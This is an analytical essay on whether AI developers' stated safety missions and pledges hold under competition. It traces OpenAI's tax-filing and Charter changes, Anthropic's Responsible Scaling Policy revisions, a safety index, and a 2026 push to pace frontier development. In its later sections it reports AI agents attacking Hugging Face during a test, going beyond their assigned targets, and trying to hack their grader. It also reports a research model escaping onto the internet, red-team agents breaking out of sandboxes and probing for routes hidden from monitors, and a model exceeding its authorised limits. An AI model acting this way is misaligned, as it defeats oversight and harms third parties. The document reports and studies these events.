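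Ellingsen and colleagues' result for players who move in turn supports the earlier point that talk matters less when rivals can see each other's conduct. Names should then matter least for visible decisions, such as releasing a model, and more for those rivals have to guess at, such as how many weeks a company tested the model before release or how much computing power it gave to safety research. If companies published those figures, they would have less need to guess at one another's conduct from speeches.

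The experiments may understate the effect of words, because the players could read exactly what each outcome was worth, whereas AI developers have to estimate it, partly from what others tell them. But if a description changes those estimates, its effect no longer comes from the label alone. If a company changed course after its chief executive called AI a race, nobody could tell whether the word had changed the staff's mood or their estimates of the rewards.

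Incentives and rules still seem to increase cooperation more reliably than names do. *Institutions and cooperation*, which pooled six decades of prisoner's dilemma and public goods experiments involving about 230,000 participants, found more cooperation when people's interests conflicted less. Of the features it examined, sanctions and communication increased cooperation the most. These effects appeared across many studies, while the effect of names sometimes disappears or reverses. A regulator should therefore choose a fine for skipping tests over a campaign against the word "race".

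The games are more like everyday life inside a company than competition between companies. An engineer deciding whether to report a worrying test result faces modest stakes, knows the people involved, and has to guess how they will react. If she objects alone, she may annoy her manager and achieve nothing, but several people objecting together could delay the release. This is an assurance game, and a leader's choice of words could plausibly change how many colleagues she expects to support her, even if her salary and the company's rivals stayed the same.

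## Whether stated missions hold when rivals press

A player who lives up to a friendly name in a laboratory game gives up a few pounds at most, but an AI developer that keeps a safety promise may lose customers, investors or its place among the leaders. Several developers have faced that risk since 2018, and they have left some record of what they promised, the pressure they were under, what they did and how they explained it.

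### OpenAI's mission on its tax forms

American charities must describe their mission each year on a form for the Internal Revenue Service, which can use the description to judge whether they deserve their tax exemption. Willison extracted OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | What OpenAI promised about safety | What it promised about money and openness |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | To "help the world build safe AI technology" | To be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and share its plans openly |
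| 2018–2020 | The same | The same on money, nothing on sharing plans |
| 2021 | To "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | The same on money |
| 2022–2023 | The same, and to build AI that "safely benefits humanity" | The same on money |
| 2024 | Nothing | Nothing |

The 2021 version sounds firmer about safety, but it also changed OpenAI's stated role from helping the world build safe AI to building it itself.

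Gioino (2026) wrote in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI had used the word "safely" in every earlier filing. But in the texts she reproduces, OpenAI mentioned safe technology every year from 2016 to 2023 and used "safely" only for 2022 and 2023.

The removal of "safely" was also less abrupt than the headlines suggested. OpenAI had already stated its mission without the word in its 2018 Charter. Its articles of incorporation use the same short sentence about benefiting all of humanity, according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against the company's restructuring. The tax filing for 2024 therefore used wording that OpenAI had used elsewhere for years. But in the Charter, OpenAI also promised "safe and beneficial AGI", and the tax form contains nothing similar.

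OpenAI's claim that it had no need to generate a financial return had been doubtful for much longer. In 2019, it set up a for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in return for a share of future profits, capped at 100 times its investment, according to Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University. OpenAI still repeated the claim to the IRS for five more tax years. In late 2024, investors put in $6.6 billion that would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional business. OpenAI dropped the claim from its IRS form for that year, which became public in November 2025.

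OpenAI said that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal" of benefiting humanity. Ebrahim thinks the changes signal that profits now come before safety, and he cites a report that OpenAI has disbanded its mission alignment team. But the attorneys general attached safety conditions to the restructuring that completed the change, so OpenAI took on stronger legal duties at about the time it weakened the wording. Ebrahim replies that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when their mission doesn't mention it. He has a point, though Delaware's attorney general has described the mission as including safe development.

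### The promise to stand aside

To honor the stop-and-assist clause in its Charter, OpenAI would have to give up the race to a competitor, a far greater sacrifice than any mission statement requires. The restructured company adopted the Charter, including this clause, in October 2025. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this "one of the key concessions that we got", according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The campaigners agreed that the clause was important but pointed out that it would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

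Six months later, Altman published principles that omit the promise. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. That goes slightly too far, since the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. But in a June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guide its work, and the stop-and-assist clause is not among them. Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not mention the Charter or explain the omission.

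Altman may have had a reason besides competition. In a blog post the same month, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and said the answer was to share the technology widely so that nobody controls it. Someone who believes this would not want to help one project reach AGI first, however careful it was. The 2018 clause assumed that a single project would build AGI and that what mattered was whether that project was good.

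The clause was always easy to avoid, because OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned, safety-conscious, and close enough to AGI. Anthropic is the obvious candidate. But in February 2026, hours after the Defense Department cut off Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on military use, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. The deal did not break the Charter, which concerns AGI, but it makes OpenAI seem unlikely to stop competing for Anthropic's sake.

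### Rules that loosen when a rival is careless

OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, on 15 April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce any adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

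A company that follows these conditions can't relax its safeguards in secret, but the conditions tie the minimum to the least careful developer. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless rival at 3. If the rival releases a dangerous system, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective. If another company then releases one with safeguards at 1, OpenAI could drop to 2. The test of overall risk offers less protection than it seems to, because OpenAI's system appears to add less risk when the systems already on the market are more dangerous.

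Google DeepMind made a similar reservation that February. In its first framework, in May 2024, it had written that it might pause development or deployment if a model approached a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready. In the 2025 version, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. It argued that some precautions do society little good unless everyone takes them. This is true of safeguards against a weapon that any of five models could help someone build, but less so of safeguards against a company losing control of its own model.

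Meta's February 2025 framework bases its risk thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If someone could already cause the same catastrophe with a rival's model, Meta's model would not meet that test, so a rival's release can loosen Meta's rule even if Meta leaves the text unchanged.

xAI has less to loosen. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that xAI had no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to a decision about deployment. A company that has not said what it will do when a model crosses a line doesn't need an exception for when its rivals cross it.

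### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic made the clearest promise of restraint, so its retreat drew the most criticism. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it said it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which became stricter as models became more capable. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the later changes to the policy.

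| Version and date | Change relevant to delay or testing |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Kept the pledge not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards; lengthened one trigger for full assessments from three months to six; replaced tests fixed in advance with a general case that a model is far from a threshold |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Decided not to keep a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching it |
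| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the pledge to pause regardless of what rivals do |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Made clear that Anthropic may consider pausing in other cases too |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrowed the definition of automated AI research, which triggers the strictest commitments |

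Anthropic gave technical reasons for most of these changes. It said, for example, that it lengthened the interval between assessments because a three-month cycle led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. Not all of the changes reduced caution. Version 2.0 also added a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research, and version 3.2 gave the trustees more power.

Anthropic gave a different reason for dropping the pause pledge. It described a collective action problem, in which the overall risk depends on every developer, so if one company paused, the developers with the weakest protections could set the pace. It added that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that governments had moved slowly and now gave priority to competitiveness, and that tests could not show clearly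 whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It said that some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to build, and cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that its highest standard for protecting models from theft was "currently not possible". According to Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

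Anthropic rejected an easier solution, defining the later safety levels so loosely that it could always comply. It deserves some credit for that, because few outsiders would have noticed. But it could also have kept the pledge until the feared situation arose, then broken it and explained why.

### What Anthropic still promises

The new policy has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Most concern models Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning those that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

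| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it thinks it has lost its significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
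| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A careless competitor is level or close behind | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing |

Anthropic has always described the last situation when explaining why it needs to be at the frontier. It is also the most likely situation, because the leading American models are nearly tied on public tests. Anthropic has therefore reserved its firmest promises for when they are easiest to keep, when it is well ahead or everyone else is careful.

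A player in an assurance game should commit to matching careful competitors, as Anthropic does. But Anthropic's commitment applies only if it has strong evidence that *every* relevant competitor is being careful. One secretive company with a highly capable model would release it from the promise, even if all the others published their safety tests.

The definition of "highly capable" further limits when the commitments apply. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly causes much of a doubling in the rate of AI progress. For example, if developers normally multiply their effective computing power by 9 each year, by tripling both their chips' output and the efficiency of their methods, doubling the rate would mean multiplying it by 81, which is two years' progress in one. Since July 2026, Anthropic has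 specified that a model does not meet this second test if AI tools dramatically speed up progress but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall rate the same. Anthropic argues that a steady rate is a strong reason to expect the trend to continue instead of accelerating. That is reasonable as a forecast, but under this rule Anthropic's AI could do a large share of its research without triggering the promises to delay.

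The new policy spreads power more widely in one respect. Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report on the dangers of its models every three to six months, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve it. If they want to proceed mainly because rivals' systems are already as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees do not profit from the risk, must also approve the report.

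### Broken promise or sensible revision?

On the LessWrong page *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic writes that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like Odysseus tied to the mast. He had been asking because he thought the company had already broken a vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward, and the employees answered that this policy, by contrast, was an explicit commitment. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company think it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any AI company's promises about safety.

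*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI, offers the best defence. It acknowledges that Anthropic dropped the pledge but stresses that the company did not lower any existing safeguards. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections it has applied since May 2025. These include *classifiers*, programs that block help with weapons by screening what users ask and what the model answers. The change affects what Anthropic will do about future models.

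The critics are right that Anthropic broke its word to people who relied on the pledge, including, perhaps, some who joined the company because of it. Such a pledge is meant to hold even when the reasons for abandoning it seem good. GovAI is also right that no model became less safe in February 2026. Two months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, which was more cautious than its new policy required.

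Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, disputes this explanation. He told Axios that AI companies had stalled regulation for years, so it was "their fault that we have the race condition in the first place". The accusation fits companies that cited China when lobbying against testing laws. It is less fair to Anthropic, whose chief executive has offered draft legislation on testing, though only after the company had relied mainly on voluntary commitments for years.

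### Testing time and computing power

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams.

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups days to assess new models, down from several months. It cited eight people familiar with the testing, who blamed competition. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, but some testers had less than a week for o3, which came out five days after the article. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work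 more efficient.

OpenAI's answer is partly convincing. A computer can run a known set of questions much faster than a team of experts, and o3 belonged to a family of models that OpenAI had tested before. GPT-4 is also an unusual baseline, because OpenAI finished training it before ChatGPT set off the commercial competition. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the tests. Automation does little to speed up the search for dangerous capabilities that nobody has thought of yet. METR, a non-profit that tests models for such capabilities, also said it had relatively little time to test o3.

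The evidence about other companies covers their published reports but not their testing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model several weeks later, saying that the release had been experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google said it was meeting them. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one the following month. Its adviser Dan Hendrycks denied that it had skipped tests for dangerous capabilities. A late report doesn't prove that the tests were short, but it prevents outsiders from checking them when the model is released.

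Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. According to Anthropic, the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the study ended. If the most informative tests take longer than a model stays current, even a developer that wants to test thoroughly has to slow its releases or rely on weaker evidence.

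In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, over the next four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Fortune later reported that the team never received that share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

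### Did the words change first?

If companies act on incentives and then revise their stated missions to match, we would expect their conduct to change before their documents do. The order differs between OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Promise | When the words changed | When practice changed | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no need for a financial return | Filing for 2024, public in November 2025 | For-profit subsidiary from 2019 | Practice |
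| OpenAI: a fifth of computing power for one safety team | OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 without announcing a new figure | Shortfall before May 2024, according to Fortune | Practice |
| OpenAI: thorough testing before release | April 2025 framework, which relies more on automated tests | Reports of shortened tests from May 2024 | Practice |
| OpenAI: AI that "safely" benefits humanity | Filing for 2024 | No change that outsiders can link to the word | Words only |
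| Anthropic: protection against theft by insiders | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 took effect on 22 May 2025 | Words |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | 24 February 2026 | No existing safeguard lowered | Words |

OpenAI's record fits the view that developers change how they describe their work after their conduct has changed. It kept making statements that were no longer true, or only partly true, until an investment or a new framework gave it a reason to revise them. In April 2025, it published its new framework only four days after the Financial Times described the shorter tests.

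Anthropic twice changed a rule before the rule could stop it. In one case, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its security standard eight days before it first had to meet that standard. It said the main danger at this level came from many users getting round a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. That may be correct, but the timing suggests the approaching deadline made Anthropic look harder at whether it could comply.

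Anthropic evidently treats its written rules as binding until it changes them, since a company that thought its policy was only public relations would not have needed to amend it before launching a model. But a developer that can rewrite a rule whenever it is about to apply has not yet shown that the rule can make it sacrifice anything. The policy does require changes to go through the board, in consultation with the trust, and Anthropic has to publish them. Anthropic was criticized in February 2026 for changing its policy, while OpenAI avoided such criticism for years by leaving an old sentence in place.

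Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's promise changed what it built. The company says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers because it had to meet the ASL-3 standard. It also says it could do this "at reasonable costs" but expects that later levels may be impossible to meet alone. By its own account, Anthropic kept the pledge while it was affordable and withdrew it when it expected that to change. This disappointed critics who expected the mission to withstand any pressure, but a purely commercial company might not have built the classifiers so soon.

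### Do companies that talk about a mission score higher?

The Future of Life Institute publishes the most detailed comparison of companies' safety practices. For its summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades on a numerical scale where 4 is an A, 2 is a C and anything near 0 is an F.

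| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Information sharing | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | D- | D- | C- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | D- | D- | C- | D | No |
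| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | F | D- | D- | No |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- | No |

The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, some by making them depend on what competitors do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a panel member, went further, saying that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Their frameworks don't go that far, since OpenAI's competitor clause has conditions and Anthropic has said it would strongly consider pausing. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the findings suggest that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a durable replacement in place.

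Of the six developers whose statements of purpose the first section compared, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise most directly to benefit humanity. They also have the three highest scores, averaging 2.32, compared with 0.81 for Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. At first sight, this supports the view that a mission protects safety. If stated missions were unrelated to safety, these three developers would still take the top three places one time in 20.

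That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the grouping depends on judgement. Meta promises superintelligence for everyone, which is also a purpose beyond the company, and counting it among the mission companies lowers their average to 2.07. A reader who sorts the companies after seeing the scores can usually find a pattern. There are also only six companies, so one can change the result.

The index also counts some public statements toward companies' grades, so it is not a fully independent check on whether companies do what they say. Ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, including whether a company's leaders speak publicly about extreme risks. The top four companies stay in the same order when that area is left out and the other five letter grades are averaged, so statements alone do not explain their lead. But the gap between companies is smaller for current harms,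 which covers how models perform in safety tests and how companies respond to serious incidents. In that area, Z.ai and Alibaba are only a third of a grade behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and ahead of Meta.

Self-selection makes it even harder to credit the mission for a company's score. Anthropic's founders cared about safety before they wrote a mission about it. The same concern could have produced both the statement and the high score, in which case adopting the statement would not improve Mistral's models. Companies also chose whether to answer the institute's survey. The average score is 1.83 for the five that answered and 0.58 for the four that did not, perhaps because careful companies are more willing to answer, or because the panel had more evidence to give them credit for. xAI failed to answer for the first time since the index began, and fell from fourth place to seventh.

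Raters' values also affect the result. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI, and its indicators include whether a company has answered its survey and whether the company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. One of the seven reviewers leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. None of the 37 indicators rewards an American lead over China, so a reader who considers that lead the most important safety measure might rank the companies differently without disputing any of the evidence.

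Comparing a company's grades over time avoids some of these difficulties, because its founders and country stay the same. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, OpenAI fell from C+ to C, while Anthropic kept its C+ despite dropping its pause pledge. Meta rose from D to D+, partly for a more detailed safety framework, although the panel says it also weakened its commitment to pause. A company's overall grade can therefore stay the same or improve while it weakens or drops the promise that would require the greatest sacrifice.

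The institute concluded that public commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" after comparing what leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI said with their business decisions and their positions on legislation. It acknowledged that it could not verify companies' claims and had to assume their official reports were truthful. None of its indicators measures how many weeks a company tested each model before release. If companies published that figure for every model, outsiders could see whether they test for less time when a rival is about to launch.

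## Whether a joint call to slow down changes what companies do

Companies that loosened their safety promises usually said that a careless rival might otherwise overtake them. A joint call for a slowdown might make each developer confident enough in the others to hold back, as in the assurance game. Leaders of most of the large American developers called for a slowdown in the second half of 2026. By early December, these companies had made enough decisions about training and releases to show whether their conduct had changed.

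### The letter, the essay and the replies

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). Amodei, two of Anthropic's other founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it. The count had reached 1,224 a day later, when thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

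Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter's signatories wanted a way to slow development if that ever became necessary, not an immediate slowdown. They also acknowledged that no company could realistically ease off alone, so the letter committed none of their employers to anything.

Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he said had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was an attack in July, when a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing models, during a test. He wrote that the agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack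 the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
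3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. He hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research before models reached critical levels of capability.

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no major developer paused. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful AI, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

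Altman agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that only withheld capabilities could keep using its unreleased models to build better ones, the process that worries Amodei most.

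Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". But later that month he and the leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which the companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

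### Which pauses the calls explain

A call to slow down can explain a company's decision only if the call came before the decision and the company did not already have sufficient reason to make it. Most of the pauses fail one of these tests.

| Decision | Date | What preceded it | How much the calls could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models for two weeks | Announced 18 August | The attack on Hugging Face | Little, since Amodei had not yet written his essay |
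| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model got onto the internet | Little |
| OpenAI shelves the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | Poor results in internal safety tests | Little |
| Anthropic and OpenAI admit outside evaluators | 15 October and 16 November | The September pledges and the White House accord | A good deal |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | Disclosed 26 October | No incident, by its own account | Possibly a good deal |

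OpenAI's August pause covered *reinforcement learning* (training by trial and reward) for models it was preparing to release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The employees' letter came three weeks before OpenAI announced the pause, but it asked the government for tools, and an attack by OpenAI's own agents gave the company a stronger reason to stop.

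The September pause followed another escape, in which a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it repaired the weaknesses and found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It then resumed training.

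That pause was meant to fix a problem, and it ended when OpenAI judged the problem fixed. Amodei wants developers to slow down even when nothing has just gone wrong.

The calls may still have made OpenAI quicker to stop. It paused more of its work in September than in August, although the September breach was much smaller. But a second escape in two months would have worried the company even without the calls. Altman also said on 12 September that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", so the company was discussing it before Amodei published his essay. The attack on Hugging Face probably prompted both the discussion and the August pause, and Amodei cited the same attack as a reason for his essay.

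OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a safety test can stop a product. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had authorised. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, less than a week before the report, so OpenAI gave up a chance to answer a rival's new model. It may not have lost much time, though, because by late October thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, was already expecting a version 6.2. The test result is enough to explain the decision without the letter or the essay.

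### Outside evaluators

The use of outside evaluators is the change in company behavior that best matches the calls. Amodei proposed it, his main rival promised the same thing that day, and both companies later gave outside evaluators access.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, as described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, with Apollo's at OpenAI, as described in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

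| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with company hardware and office space | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Company's power over reports | May require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | May redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
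| Evaluator's reply | May publicly dispute redactions | May explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| Use of conversations with staff | Not specified in the announcement | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |

thezvi welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the scheme as a way to honour the White House accord and did not mention his pledge. This makes it harder to credit Amodei's essay for OpenAI's decision, since the company might have appointed auditors to satisfy the government, as several developers had published safety frameworks to meet the Seoul deadline.

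Both companies had also resisted at first. Reuters reported in October that they had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as talks continued, according to a person familiar with them. Its relationship with METR helped, since METR had reviewed several of its Risk Reports over the previous year. The call therefore seems to have extended a practice Anthropic had already begun.

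Amodei has described why rivals might copy a practice like this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, but it suggests that companies will copy the kinds of restraint that recruits notice. Recruits can see whether a company admits evaluators, and admitting them is a small sacrifice compared with releasing a model late.

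The evaluators do not decide how fast a company goes, since neither set of published terms allows them to stop a training run or a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such schemes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. The companies also choose who evaluates them. Still, METR can now publish findings that outsiders could not have learned from a company's own reports. In November, it found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

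### What Anthropic told investors

A company has to describe its mission differently when it sells shares, because it can face legal trouble for hiding a risk from buyers. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, six weeks after Amodei's first essay.

Anthropic's founders kept the mission in their letter to prospective shareholders, calling the company a "deeply values-driven organization" founded largely to help the world realise AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company devoted 93 of its IPO filing's 335 pages to risks, including the possibility that AI could progress beyond its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of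 risks* that Anthropic wanted investors "to fund a race" even though it admitted that its models might become powerful faster than it could make them safe.

Anthropic was franker about competition in its filing for investors than it is on its page about its purpose. thezvi reads the filing to mean that Anthropic plans to "close the loop", so that AI builds better AI, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concluded that Anthropic will admit evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will carry out the rest of the pacing plan only if the whole industry does. The business plan and the essays both concern recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic needs for its business but wants Congress to restrain.

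Anthropic has financial reasons not to slow down alone. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Since late 2025 it has also committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, regardless of its sales. It warned that its safety measures might let less cautious rivals improve their models faster. With those commitments and customers who move quickly to new models, it would lose money quickly if its next model were late.

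OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list its shares so that it can see how the market receives Anthropic. It has therefore not had to tell stock-market investors how much a slowdown would cost it.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

In his November essay, Amodei said Anthropic had postponed *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January, and would extend the delay if its work on safety and security was unsatisfactory by then. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which let Anthropic move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its systems.

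This is the sacrifice that the new language is most likely to explain. It came after the September essay, it resembles what Amodei asked for, and Anthropic was not recovering from a particular failure. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Outsiders have good reasons for doubt, though. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a model for more than a month, but said this was to protect the model from theft. The blogger still believes the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. He also notes that it released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.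 Earlier, he adds, it had held back Mythos from February to June, a longer delay that came before any joint call.

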